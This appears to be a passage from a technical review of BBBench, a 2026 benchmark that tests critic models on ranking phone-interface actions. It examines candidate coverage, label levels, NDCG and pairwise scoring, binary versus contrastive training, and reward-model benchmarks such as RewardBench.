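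The view hierarchy probably fills many of the gaps. Im and colleagues chose only tasks for which it was available at every step. Ben Akouche, Nancel and colleagues (2026) note in *TargetFinder* that many third-party desktop programs don't support the accessibility tools that would expose their buttons and menus, so the same method could miss more of them in those programs.

Sun and colleagues don't report what share of elements the two sources found together. If a button is missing from the list of candidates, a critic could score it above every listed action without losing any credit. MobiBench averages 36.5 interface elements per screen, while BBBench has about 22 taps per screen. The difference doesn't prove that any are missing, because some elements don't respond to taps and BBBench uses only about one in seven of MobiBench's screens. However, when Sun and colleagues parsed screens from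 two other datasets to train their own critic, they obtained about 58 wrong candidates per screen, and they don't explain why the benchmark has so many fewer.

No list can include every text that an agent might type. For the YouTube task, "OpenAI", "Open AI" and "OpenAI channel" could all be good searches. BBBench has about 690 typing candidates on 591 pages, and one on the YouTube page is an empty string. If every page has a placeholder like this, only about 100 typing candidates contain real text, which is too few to test in detail whether a critic can distinguish good search terms from bad ones. The listed action types don't include long presses.

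Some actions also appear more than once. The "Subscribe" button and its edge are separate candidates, as are the left and right sides of the search bar. Comparing the page's six Suboptimal actions with the Optimal ones therefore gives 12 pairs, but counting the button once would give six. A critic that misjudges the button may lose credit twice for the same mistake. Duplicates may also partly explain why BBBench has 3.8 task-advancing candidates per page, compared with about three in MobiBench, though extra valid actions or the choice of pages could contribute.

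BBBench has another gap because it takes its screens from MobiBench. MobiBench always continues along its default route, which is often the shortest one, so an agent never sees what happens after a wrong turn. Im and colleagues acknowledge that MobiBench can't test recovery from mistakes. They also found that it overestimated the agent's success on 16 tasks with crowded screens, at 47.9% compared with 17.4% from human judges. In BBBench, going back is a candidate on almost every page, but it will rarely be the best action when the agent has made no mistakes. A critic that always scored it low would do well on BBBench but could leave a real agent stuck in the wrong app.

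### Candidates that a policy would never propose

In use, a critic scores only the actions that its policy samples, about five distinct actions per step in Fan and colleagues' tests. A BBBench page has about 22 Unrelated Errors alone, and a competent policy would propose few of them. One example, on the YouTube page, is opening an app with no name. A critic could improve its BBBench result by learning to rank such actions last, but that would not help an agent whose policy never proposes them.

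Sun and colleagues' hard negatives partly answer this objection, because a model actually proposed them. One experiment suggests that such errors are also more useful for training than elements parsed from the screen. Sun and colleagues trained two versions of their critic with the same number of hard negatives. One version learned from the parsed elements that an earlier version had scored highest, and the other from mistakes sampled from a vision-language model. On tasks from AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone use, the version trained on parsed elements ranked the right action first in 60.5% of cases, and the version trained on sampled mistakes did so in 66.2%. But Sun and colleagues don't report how many of BBBench's candidates came from sampling, so it is hard to judge how far the hard negatives offset the easy ones.

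A full set has the further advantage that it doesn't depend on one policy. If a benchmark contains only the mistakes of a particular model, it may become less relevant when developers replace that model. With labels for every candidate, they can instead weight the candidates by how often their own policy proposes them. Suppose a critic ranks the candidates without ties, and let Tᵣ be the probability that the policy proposes the candidate at rank r or one further down the list. If the policy samples N actions independently, then

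probability that the agent takes the candidate at rank r = (Tᵣ)ᴺ − (Tᵣ₊₁)ᴺ.

Suppose a policy on the YouTube page proposes "Subscribe" 50% of the time, clearing the search 25%, the avatar 20% and going back 5%. An agent that draws eight samples will clear the search 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸) if the critic ranks that action first among the four, and will subscribe 99.6% of the time if the critic ranks "Subscribe" first. The order of the other 32 candidates affects neither result.

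The objection therefore applies more to averaging over all candidates than to labelling them all. Labelling every candidate keeps all the labels available, and a developer can ignore any that turn out to be irrelevant. The calculation still requires matching each proposal to a labelled candidate, which will often fail for typed text.

### Agreement and rare labels

Sun and colleagues don't report how often their three annotators agreed. Ben Akouche and colleagues labelled buttons and other elements on desktop screens, then had three people relabel 15 of the images. The new labels had an average F1 of 0.933 against the originals. Im and colleagues report 93.0% agreement among human judges deciding whether an agent had completed whole tasks. Neither figure measures how consistently people can tell a Suboptimal action from a Semantic Distractor.

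A simple percentage would also be misleading for BBBench because most candidates have the same label. If two annotators assigned labels at random in the benchmark's proportions, they would agree on

0.089² + 0.036² + 0.158² + 0.718² ≈ 0.55,

or 55% of candidates. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

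With 90% observed agreement, kappa would be 0.78. Even that score could conceal labelling errors that affect the rarest level. If 5% of the Semantic Distractors really belong among the Suboptimal actions, that is 144 candidates, which is less than 1% of the benchmark but 22% of the present Suboptimal group. Agreement figures for each pair of neighbouring levels would be more useful than one overall number.

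Sun and colleagues say there are few Suboptimal actions because pages seldom offer a valid but roundabout route, and because such routes take a lot of work to verify. The 652 examples average about one per page, but the YouTube page has six, so they are probably unevenly spread. A page without any can't be used to test whether a critic prefers an inefficient action to a useless one. Sun and colleagues don't report how many pages have at least one, but the number may be well below 591.

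### No level for harm

The levels describe progress and relevance, and none marks an action as harmful or irreversible. BBBench therefore can't show whether a critic avoids the irreversible mistakes that Wang and colleagues built their critic to prevent.

BBBench's order of levels could sometimes place a harmful mistake above a less harmful one. In Wanyan and colleagues' file-renaming example, tapping "delete" doesn't advance the task, but BBBench's rules would probably make the tap a Semantic Distractor because deleting and renaming are both file operations. A pointless scroll would be an Unrelated Error, one level lower. A critic that ranked the scroll above the tap would lose credit, even though the scroll is the safer mistake.

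Among actions that advance the task, the scale ranks faster ones higher. In the sweater example, "Buy Now" ranks above "Add to Cart" because it takes fewer steps, although the cart may let the user check the size and price before paying.

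## How BBBench scores critics, and what the scores show

Sun and colleagues score a critic on BBBench with NDCG and pairwise preference accuracy (PPA). For NDCG, they set the gain at 2^level − 1, which gives an Optimal action a gain of 7, a Suboptimal action 3, a Semantic Distractor 1 and an Unrelated Error 0. They divide each gain by the usual discount, log₂(r + 1), where r is the action's rank, so an Optimal action adds 7 points in first place, 4.42 in second, 3.5 in third and 2.21 in eighth. They report NDCG over the first eight ranks (NDCG@8), the first sixteen, and all candidates.

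With these gains, NDCG mostly measures how high a critic ranks the Optimal actions. The average BBBench page has roughly three Optimal actions, one Suboptimal action, five Distractors and 22 Unrelated Errors. The ideal order of such a page has a DCG of 17.90, with 83% coming from the three Optimal actions. A critic that put the Suboptimal action below all five Distractors but ordered everything else perfectly would still have an NDCG of 0.99.

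PPA covers what NDCG does not measure. Sun and colleagues report it as three figures, one for each pair of neighbouring levels: Optimal over Suboptimal, Suboptimal over Distractor, and Distractor over Unrelated. Keeping the figures separate prevents the 13,057 Unrelated Errors from outweighing the rarer levels.

Because PPA compares only neighbouring levels, it never compares an Optimal action directly with a Distractor (a plausible mistake), which is the comparison that matters when a policy proposes one of each. A page without a Suboptimal action adds nothing to the first two figures, so on such a page only NDCG falls if a critic ranks a Distractor above the Optimal action.

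### Eleven scored candidates

Sun and colleagues print the scores that three critics gave to 11 of the 36 candidates for the YouTube page, where the task is to find OpenAI and subscribe. The critics are their own BBCritic, the GAIA critic, and GPT-5, a general model they prompted to judge actions.

| Candidate | Level | BBCritic | GAIA | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Subscribe" | 3 | 8.56 | −4.66 | 2.90 |
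| Tap the edge of "Subscribe" | 3 | 8.50 | −4.62 | 2.90 |
| Open the channel menu | 2 | 7.66 | −5.09 | 0.80 |
| Tap OpenAI's avatar | 2 | 7.47 | −5.09 | 0.30 |
| Clear the search | 1 | 7.38 | −3.98 | 0.35 |
| Tap the search bar, right side | 1 | 7.12 | −3.92 | 0.20 |
| Tap the search bar, left side | 1 | 6.81 | −4.16 | 0.40 |
| Go to the home screen | 0 | 6.78 | −4.56 | −0.90 |
| Go back | 0 | 5.91 | −4.56 | 0.20 |
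| Open an app with no name | 0 | 5.31 | −3.81 | −0.80 |
| Type an empty string | 0 | 5.28 | −4.84 | 0.30 |

Sun and colleagues don't compute the two measures for this page, so the next table gives values calculated from the printed scores. Each tied candidate gets the average of the weights for the tied ranks.

| | BBCritic | GAIA | GPT-5 | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, Optimal over Suboptimal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
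| PPA, Suboptimal over Distractor | 100% | 0% | 67% | 50% |
| PPA, Distractor over Unrelated | 100% | 75% | 88% | 50% |
| NDCG, 11 candidates | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

In GAIA's column, both "Subscribe" taps outscore both Suboptimal actions, so all four of those pairs are correct. The Suboptimal actions have the lowest scores, so they lose all six comparisons with Distractors. Each of the three Distractors beats three of the four Unrelated Errors and loses to the fourth, the app with no name, which gives nine correct pairs out of 12. GAIA ranks the nameless app first, the three search controls next, and the "Subscribe" taps only seventh and eighth. The ranking's DCG is 7.81, against an ideal of 15.28.

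The 100% in this column is misleading because GAIA scores the right button below every Distractor, and PPA doesn't count comparisons between those two levels. Of all 44 pairs of unequal quality among the 11 candidates, GAIA orders 34% correctly.

GPT-5's scores show the opposite problem. It scored the avatar, a Suboptimal action, below two of the three Distractors and level with typing an empty string. This mistake lowers PPA to 67% but lowers NDCG by barely 0.01. Even a critic that ranked all three Distractors above both Suboptimal actions, for a PPA of 0%, would have an NDCG of 0.97 here.

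BBCritic orders all four levels correctly on this page. Its narrowest margin is between the left side of the search bar (6.81) and the home button (6.78). Sun and colleagues chose the page as an illustration, and their critic does far worse on the middle levels across the benchmark.

### What a random order would score

Sun and colleagues publish no random baseline for NDCG, so their figures need one. In a random order, every candidate is equally likely to land at every rank, and

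expected NDCG = (average gain × sum of the rank weights) / (DCG of the ideal order).

On the average page described above, the gains of the 31 candidates add up to 29, and the rank weights 1/log₂(r + 1) add up to 9.36. A random ranking therefore has an expected DCG of 29/31 × 9.36, or 8.76, and dividing by the ideal DCG of 17.90 gives an NDCG of 0.49. With two Optimal actions instead of three, and one more Unrelated Error, it is 0.45. Pages average 2.7 Optimal actions but vary a good deal, so 0.47 is a reasonable but rough estimate of the chance level for the whole benchmark. The same calculation gives about 0.20 for NDCG@8 and 0.30 for NDCG@16.

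The lowest possible NDCG over all candidates is also well above zero, because even the last action on the list gets some credit. Ranking the average page in exactly reverse order would score about 0.33. The usable range for a critic runs from roughly 0.47 to 1, so a five-point difference covers about twice as much of that range as it would of a 0-to-1 scale.

### The published scores

Sun and colleagues released these results in May 2026 and say they accessed the general models in January 2026. No scores for newer models seem to have appeared since. The table shows NDCG multiplied by 100, as they report it, and adds estimated chance levels.

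| Model | NDCG@8 | NDCG, all | Optimal over Suboptimal | Suboptimal over Distractor | Distractor over Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 84.5 | 77.4% | 59.8% | 75.0% |
| BBCritic-7B | 75.1 | 83.2 | 78.7% | 52.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9 | 80.7 | 80.3% | 48.0% | 69.6% |
| BBCritic-3B | 70.5 | 80.6 | 81.0% | 51.2% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.0 | 77.8 | 74.3% | 46.9% | 57.6% |
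| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 64.5 | 76.8 | 86.9% | 47.2% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.0 | 75.2 | 75.2% | 52.3% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.9 | 72.6 | 80.7% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| GAIA | 46.2 | 63.5 | 77.2% | 45.7% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.1 | 55.5 | 66.6% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 6.4 | 38.5 | 26.5% | 47.6% | 37.0% |
| Random order (estimate) | 20 | 47 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

GPT-5 scores highest, narrowly ahead of the much smaller BBCritic-7B. A random order scores an NDCG of 47, and GPT-5 covers about 71% of the range from there to a perfect score, BBCritic-7B 68%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 58% and GAIA 31%. BBCritic-7B is a further-trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the training raised its NDCG about five points above that of the prompted base model.

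GUI-Critic-R1's score of 38.5 is below chance and not far above the score for ranking everything backwards. The way ties are treated can't explain this, because PPA gives ties half credit and GUI-Critic-R1's PPA is below 50% in all three columns. Reversing its scores would raise its PPA for Optimal over Suboptimal from 26.5% to 73.5%.

The Suboptimal over Distractor column deserves the most attention. Sun and colleagues give binary critics' failure at this boundary as their main reason for building BBCritic, and their chart shows those critics' scores for the two levels overlapping. Yet BBCritic-7B gets only 52.7% and BBCritic-3B 51.2%. Only GPT-5 (59.8%) and Gemini 3 Pro (62.5%) are clearly above chance, and neither was specially trained as a critic.

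The paper gives no margins of error, so it's hard to tell how clearly the critics beat chance. Pairs from the same page aren't independent, so the number of pages matters more than the number of pairs. Suppose 200 of the 591 pages have both Suboptimal actions and Distractors, and a critic's success rate varies across those pages with a standard deviation of 40 points. The standard error would then be about 2.8 points, which would put BBCritic-7B one standard error above chance and Gemini 3 Pro more than four. If the PPA pools all pairs, a page like the YouTube one, with six Suboptimal actions and four Distractors, contributes 24 pairs, while a more typical page contributes five.

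Doubtful labels at this boundary, such as the avatar's, explain only part of the poor results. If a third of the Suboptimal actions were really Distractors, a perfect critic would do no better than chance on comparisons involving them, but it would still get about 83% of all comparisons at this boundary right. A more likely cause is that Distractors are, by definition, related to the instruction. A critic that mainly detects relatedness will score the search bar highly when the instruction mentions searching, even if the agent has already searched. BBCritic is especially prone to this error because it scores an action by its similarity to the instruction, and the description of its encoder mentions the instruction and screenshot but not the earlier steps.

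Gemini 3 Flash scores only 0.4 points higher on NDCG over all candidates than on NDCG@8, and Gemini 3 Pro only 1.7 points higher. Every other model in the table gains at least 5.8 points, since good actions missing from the first eight ranks earn some credit further down. The Gemini models would show this pattern if some candidates or whole pages had no readable rating. Sun and colleagues don't discuss the pattern, but if that is the cause, the NDCG figures understate how well these two models rank.

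### Different critics, different kinds of score

The table also combines scores obtained in several ways. Sun and colleagues ask general models for a rating from 0 to 10. For binary critics such as GAIA and GUI-Critic-R1, they take the logit of the word "Correct", which is the raw number a language model computes for a possible next word before converting all these numbers into probabilities. They then apply a sigmoid function, which maps the logit to a value between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the scores.

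A single logit is an odd choice of score, because adding the same amount to the logits of all words leaves every probability unchanged. Only differences between logits affect what the model answers. The GAIA critic accepts an action when "correct" is more probable than "wrong", but the logit for "correct" can be higher for one action than for another only because all the logits are higher.

This evidently happened on the YouTube page. GAIA accepted the two "Subscribe" taps, which scored −4.66 and −4.62, and rejected opening an app with no name, which scored higher, at −3.81. If the score tracked the verdict, a rejected action couldn't score higher than an accepted one. Wang and colleagues' own selection rule puts accepted actions first, so the agent would have tapped "Subscribe" rather than trying to open the app with no name, as it would under BBBench's reading. Moving the two accepted actions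 to the front, without changing the rest of GAIA's order, raises NDCG on the 11 candidates from 0.51 to 0.94.

This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. GAIA's critic and GUI-Critic-R1 were both trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but score lower than it on BBBench. Sun and colleagues take the drop as evidence that binary training destroys a model's ability to judge degrees of quality. But they scored Qwen2.5-VL-7B by its written ratings and the two critics by a logit, so the drop may come from the training, the scoring or both. Ranking the critics by the probability of "correct" relative to "wrong" would help separate the effects of training and scoring, and would be easy to do, especially as several of the same researchers worked on GAIA.

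Fan and colleagues did read the two critics that way, on other data. They took GUI-Critic-R1's score after its reasoning, a detail that BBBench's protocol leaves open. GUI-Critic-R1 then ranked real proposals somewhat better than chance and improved the choice of actions for all three policies they tried. The average share of correct steps over six datasets rose from 60.7% to 61.9% for GUI-R1-3B, from 65.4% to 66.0% for GUI-R1-7B and from 46.7% to 53.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On web tasks outside its training data, the second version of GAIA's critic raised GUI-R1-3B's share from 38.0% to 45.3%. These tests used different candidates and labels from BBBench's, and the agent kept its default action unless another scored sufficiently higher. Still, a critic that ranked actions backwards would be unlikely to produce such gains.

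Written ratings often tie. When Fan and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-VL-235B for a probability from 0 to 100, it answered 95 for 56% of 107,767 candidates, and 85, 90, 95 or 100 for 82% of them. If ratings from 0 to 10 are whole numbers, 31 candidates must share 11 values. Ties pull PPA toward 50%, so some of the general models may be better at separating the middle levels than their figures suggest. Yes-or-no verdicts are even coarser. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) compares critics that judge ten complete attempts at each of 113 phone tasks, and notes that several attempts often get the same score because all the critics return only yes or no.

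GPT-5's printed scores don't fit the stated protocol either. They run from −0.90 to 2.90 instead of 0 to 10, and come with verdicts such as "Optimal Correct", "Semantic Error" and "Unrelated", which closely resemble the names of BBBench's levels. GPT-5's prompt may have included a description of the levels. If so, GPT-5 received information that BBCritic and the binary critics did not.

### Why binary training might flatten the order

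Sun and colleagues also have a theoretical argument, and it doesn't depend on how anyone reads the scores. Binary critics usually learn by minimising a penalty called binary cross-entropy. For a wrong action with score s, the penalty is −log(1 − σ(s)), where σ is the sigmoid function. Training lowers the score in proportion to the slope of the penalty, which is

slope for a wrong action = σ(s).

The slope depends only on that action's score. If the critic gives the Wi-Fi switch a probability of 0.6 when the user wants airplane mode, training lowers that score equally hard whether the airplane-mode switch has 0.9 or 0.3. Sun and colleagues expect this to push all wrong actions toward one end of the scale and all right ones toward the other, losing the degrees in between. They also expect training to force the critic to fit doubtful labels, because a reasonable detour labelled wrong draws the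 same penalty as an obvious mistake.

Their alternative is contrastive training, which compares the candidates with one another. BBCritic turns the instruction and screenshot into one list of numbers, or vector. It turns each action into another, using a copy of the screenshot with a red circle where the tap would land. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is high when they point in similar directions. For one right action with score s⁺ and wrong actions with scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the penalty, known as InfoNCE, is

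L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sₖ/τ)) ].

The fraction is the right action's share of a total, and the slope for wrong action k is that action's share of the same total, divided by τ. The constant τ, set at 0.02, controls how much small differences in similarity count.

Suppose the airplane-mode switch has a similarity of 0.20, the Wi-Fi switch 0.18, and "Display" and "Wallpaper" 0.10 each. The shares are 72%, 27%, 0.5% and 0.5%, so training pushes the Wi-Fi switch down about 55 times as hard as "Display" or "Wallpaper". Once the airplane-mode switch reaches 0.30, the Wi-Fi switch's share falls to about 0.25% and training almost stops pushing it down. It can stay at 0.18, well above "Display". A contrastive critic can therefore keep an order among wrong actions even though its labels don't rank them.

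The argument has a gap, because separate penalties don't force a flat order. If 30% of actions that look a certain way are right in the training data, binary cross-entropy is lowest when the critic scores them 0.3, so it will rank them above actions that are right 5% of the time. With enough data, both methods would tend to rank actions by how often they are right. The methods differ in how efficiently they learn this ranking, and only experiments can measure that difference.

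Contrastive training also doesn't supply the missing labels. BBCritic's data, like the labels in *Bel*, count only the recorded action as right, so a slower route such as "Network & internet" is usually treated as wrong. Because it resembles the right answer, it may even be among the actions that training penalizes most. BBCritic could still rank some detours above mistakes because of its base model or recordings in which people took the slower route, but nothing in the training teaches that ranking directly. Its near-chance result on Suboptimal over Distractor is roughly what one would expect from such training.

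BBCritic can find the best of several proposals, but its training doesn't set a score above which a proposal is good enough, which is also a problem for developers who want a fixed threshold. Adding a constant to all of a page's scores leaves the InfoNCE loss unchanged, just as it leaves a Bradley–Terry reward model's predictions unchanged.

### The same data with two penalties

To isolate the effect of the penalty, Sun and colleagues trained BBCritic-3B on the same screens with each penalty, using 2, 4, 8 or 16 wrong actions per right one. They then had each version choose among sampled actions on tasks from AndroidControl.

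| | 2 wrong actions | 16 wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps, binary cross-entropy | 54.4% | 50.8% |
| Correct steps, InfoNCE | 65.6% | 66.4% |
| Margin, binary cross-entropy | +0.24 | −0.30 |
| Margin, InfoNCE | +0.78 | +0.96 |

The margin is the average score of right actions minus that of wrong ones. The binary version's margin was −0.30, so it scored wrong actions higher on average. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper for contrastive training, because both versions use the same data and base model. The 11-point gap at the smallest number of wrong actions is also much larger than the 0.8 points InfoNCE gained from more wrong actions.

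But the binary critic in this experiment is a weak example of binary training. The InfoNCE results closely match the 66.5% that Sun and colleagues report for BBCritic-3B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the policy, and that policy alone gets 57.9%. If the experiment used the same policy, the agent did worse with the binary critic than with no critic. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the GAIA critic, also trained on binary labels, raised the same policy's share of correct steps from 60.6% to 63.8%. GAIA was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong actions, all proposed by real agents, while Sun and colleagues' binary critic was trained on up to 16 screen elements for each right answer. Sun and colleagues also kept every other training setting fixed, which may have favoured the penalty they had chosen those settings for.

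The full training has two stages. The first uses elements parsed from the screen as wrong actions, and the second adds mistakes sampled from a vision-language model. On AndroidControl, BBCritic-3B scores 66.5% with both stages, 61.3% without the second, and 64.3% without the first. Yet in the experiment with 16 wrong actions, first-stage data alone gave 66.4%. Either the roughly 58 wrong actions per screen in the normal first stage lower the score, or some other setting differed between the two experiments.

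The second-stage results on BBBench are similarly puzzling. Sun and colleagues report that using sampled mistakes instead of parsed elements that the critic had ranked highly raises NDCG over all candidates from 69.8 to 80.5. PPA rises much less, from 79.3% to 79.6% for Optimal over Suboptimal and from 47.5% to 51.2% for Suboptimal over Distractor. Elsewhere they list BBCritic-3B's NDCG over all candidates as 70.5, but the main results give that figure as its NDCG@8. The 69.8 may also be an NDCG@8, in which case most of the improvement on BBBench comes from comparing two different measures.

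The amount of training data matters less. When BBCritic-3B is trained on all of the AndroidControl training data instead of a quarter of it, its PPA rises from 80.6% to 80.9% for Optimal over Suboptimal and from 48.2% to 51.2% for Suboptimal over Distractor. These changes are within the likely margin of error.

### Ranking and rejecting on live tasks

BBCritic does well at selecting actions on recorded phone tasks. With eight proposals per step from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BBCritic-7B raised the share of correct steps on AndroidControl by 9.8 points, compared with 3.2 for GAIA in a test by GAIA's developers. BBCritic's lead is less consistent when UI-TARS-1.5 is the policy. Sun and colleagues report a gain of 14.0 points for BBCritic-7B and list 7.4 for GAIA, but in Wang and colleagues' own results GAIA raised the score from 55.8% to 65.6%, a gain of 9.8. On another dataset, GUI-Odyssey, GAIA gained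 17.3 points and BBCritic 15.9, but GAIA started from a much lower score.

For the live AndroidWorld tasks, Sun and colleagues ran all the critics themselves, with Qwen2.5-VL as the agent.

| Critic | How the agent used it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 25.5% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | repeated rejection | 29.4% |
| GAIA | repeated rejection | 27.2% |
| GAIA | ranking | 26.8% |
| BBCritic-3B | ranking | 29.8% |
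| BBCritic-7B | ranking | 30.2% |

BBCritic-7B has the best result on AndroidWorld, but GUI-Critic-R1 is only 0.8 points behind, which is less than one of the benchmark's 116 tasks. The two perform almost equally well in live use even though, on BBBench, GUI-Critic-R1 ranks worse than chance and BBCritic-7B scores 45 NDCG points higher. GAIA's two results are about half a task apart, which is too close to show whether ranking or rejecting works better for it.

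Part of the explanation is that rejection doesn't need an order. Suppose an agent's proposal is right with probability p, and the critic accepts right proposals with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. After a rejection, the agent draws a fresh proposal and executes it. The chance of a right action is then pa + [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]p, which simplifies to

improvement = p(1 − p)(a − b).

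Any critic that accepts right actions more often than wrong ones helps. With p = 0.6, a = 0.7 and b = 0.45, the improvement is six points per step. A critic could meet this condition even if it ranked the 31 candidates on a page badly, because only its verdicts on actual proposals matter. Those verdicts may also be better than its BBBench scores indicate, given how the scores were obtained.

Besides rejecting actions, GUI-Critic-R1 gives the agent advice for its next try, but BBBench gives critics no credit for good advice. On one part of Wanyan and colleagues' test, the action GUI-Critic-R1 suggested matched the right answer 52% of the time. In their own AndroidWorld trial, GUI-Critic-R1 raised the agent's success rate from 22.4% to 27.6%, while the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the same role lowered it to 20.3%. On BBBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 39 points higher than GUI-Critic-R1.

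A critic's advice can also mislead an agent. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* tests GUI-Critic-R1 with two newer agents on web, phone and desktop tasks. The critic raised the average success rate of Qwen3-VL-32B from 31.0% to 32.4% but lowered that of Gemini 3 Flash from 41.4% to 36.1%. On the phone tasks, for which GUI-Critic-R1 was built, Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 44.2% to 49.3% and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 58.0% to 53.6%. A stronger agent makes fewer obvious mistakes, so a and b move closer together, and a retry guided by a weaker model's suggestion may be worse than the original proposal.

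Ranking and rejecting also fail in different cases. Sun and colleagues point out that repeated rejection gets stuck when the critic wrongly rejects every proposal, whereas ranking always yields a choice. By contrast, *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* argues that an agent with only bad proposals needs feedback on what is wrong with them.

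## Reward models for text and images: from pairs to four answers to full rankings

Two years before BBBench, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) released *RewardBench*, the first general benchmark for reward models that score written answers. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, safety and reasoning, and each comes with one preferred and one rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets a point if the preferred one scores higher, so guessing would earn 50%.

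### What a pair adds to a single label

A pair of answers to the same prompt shows which one a reward model scores higher, whereas a single label per page does not. The result also doesn't depend on how scores compare across prompts.

However, a single pair leaves most of the list untested. On the earlier page with 31 candidates, the critic ranks one wrong action first and the right one second. A test that pairs the right action with a randomly chosen wrong one would catch this mistake once in 30 draws, hardly better than once in 31 with a single label.

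A label on a pair also doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is. Lambert and colleagues partly controlled for this by taking some pairs from MT Bench, a set of chatbot answers rated from 1 to 10. Their easy pairs match a 10 with a 1, and their hard pairs, which belong to a section called Chat Hard, match a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6. ArmoRM, the best model in 2024 with 89.0% overall, scored 96.9% on the ordinary chat section and 76.8% on Chat Hard. The smaller gaps in quality probably explain part of the difference, but about 70% of Chat Hard consists of answers that researchers designed to fool AI judges.

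### One right answer among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of answers per prompt from two to four. Outside one small section, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and that were not in any public dataset. Older benchmarks often reused prompts from other tests, which developers may already have used to tune their models.

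The last column gives the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in 2025.

| Domain | Prompts | What the wrong answers do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | contain factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | reach a wrong result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | mishandle a risky request, for example by explaining how to build a tattoo gun | 96.7 |
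| Focus | 495 | answer a slightly different question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | name something outside a set of equally good answers | 81.2 |

The overall score, 84.1 for this model, is the unweighted average of the six scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

Malik and colleagues produced the wrong answers in several ways. For Factuality, they collected ordinary mistakes from language models and also told models to insert subtle errors. GPT-4o judged each answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of prompts where the two disagreed. Like the GPT-4o filter on GUI-Critic-Test, this probably removes hard cases along with bad labels. Reward models found the ordinary mistakes harder to spot than the inserted ones, so a test with only inserted errors would have overstated their accuracy.

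For Precise instruction following, a program checks whether each answer obeys the rule. All four answers to a prompt come from the same language model, so a reward model can't score well by preferring the model that writes better. For Focus, a language model rewrites the prompt, and the wrong answers respond to the rewritten version. One prompt is about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and one of its wrong answers covers the environmental damage.

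The Ties section has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", with seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. Its score combines two conditions. Every right answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. A model that gives "red" 4, "green" 2.5 and "brown" 1.5 meets the first condition but fails the second, because green beats brown by 1 while red beats green by 1.5.

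The second condition is the only part of the benchmark that depends on the scale of the scores. If the developer passes these three scores through a sigmoid, they become 0.98, 0.92 and 0.82, and the model meets both conditions with the same ranking. The sigmoid makes no difference to best-of-N selection, but Malik and colleagues had training in mind, where a policy that gets much more reward for "red" than for "green" will learn to output only "red". The Ties format also doesn't suit judges that must name one best answer, so *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves it out of its evaluation.

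### Why three comparisons are harder than one

Suppose a reward model prefers the right answer to any given wrong one with probability 0.8. To pick it from four, the model must win three comparisons. If these are independent, the probability is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51%. With eight candidates it would be 0.8⁷, or 21%. A four-answer test is therefore much harder than a test on pairs even if each comparison is no harder than before.

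Real comparisons aren't independent, because all three involve the right answer's score. If the model happens to score that answer very high, it will probably beat all three wrong ones, and if it scores it low, it may lose to several. Let F(s) be the probability that a wrong answer scores below s, and suppose that the wrong answers' scores are independent of one another and of the right answer's score. Then

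accuracy on pairs = average of F(s), and accuracy among four = average of F(s)³,

where s varies with the right answer's score. The average of a cube is never smaller than the cube of the average, so accuracy among four is at least 51%. It can't exceed 80%, since the model must win the first comparison in any case. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, it comes to 61%.

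Wrong answers can also share a fault. One math prompt in *RewardBench 2* asks for the type of a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and all three wrong answers call it obtuse. A reward model that makes the same error would probably lose all three comparisons, and one that doesn't would win all three. Such prompts push accuracy among four answers toward 80%.

The dependence can also be negative if a test designer gives each wrong answer a different fault. A model might then lose exactly one comparison on many prompts. With an average success rate of 0.8 per comparison, it could fail on as many as 60% of prompts, for an accuracy of 40%.

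### How far scores fell

Malik and colleagues found that models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the first version. Most of the drop could come from requiring the right answer to beat three wrong answers instead of one. One of their own reward models scored 88.9% on the first version and 72.6% on the second. If it had an independent 88.9% chance of beating each wrong answer, it would beat all three about 70% of the time (0.889³). The new questions may also be harder, but the overall scores don't show how much each change contributes. Measuring accuracy against each wrong answer separately would show this.

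The change leaves more room to distinguish strong models. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skywork's reward model scores 92.8% on RM-Bench, another test built from pairs, but 84.1% on *RewardBench 2*, where the best scores in the paper's comparison are only slightly higher. The paper's own system, in which a language model follows a written procedure and consults checklists and tools, scored 85.0% in June 2026, and 86.0% when it also received material specific to each prompt. The same language model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 81.1% without the procedure.

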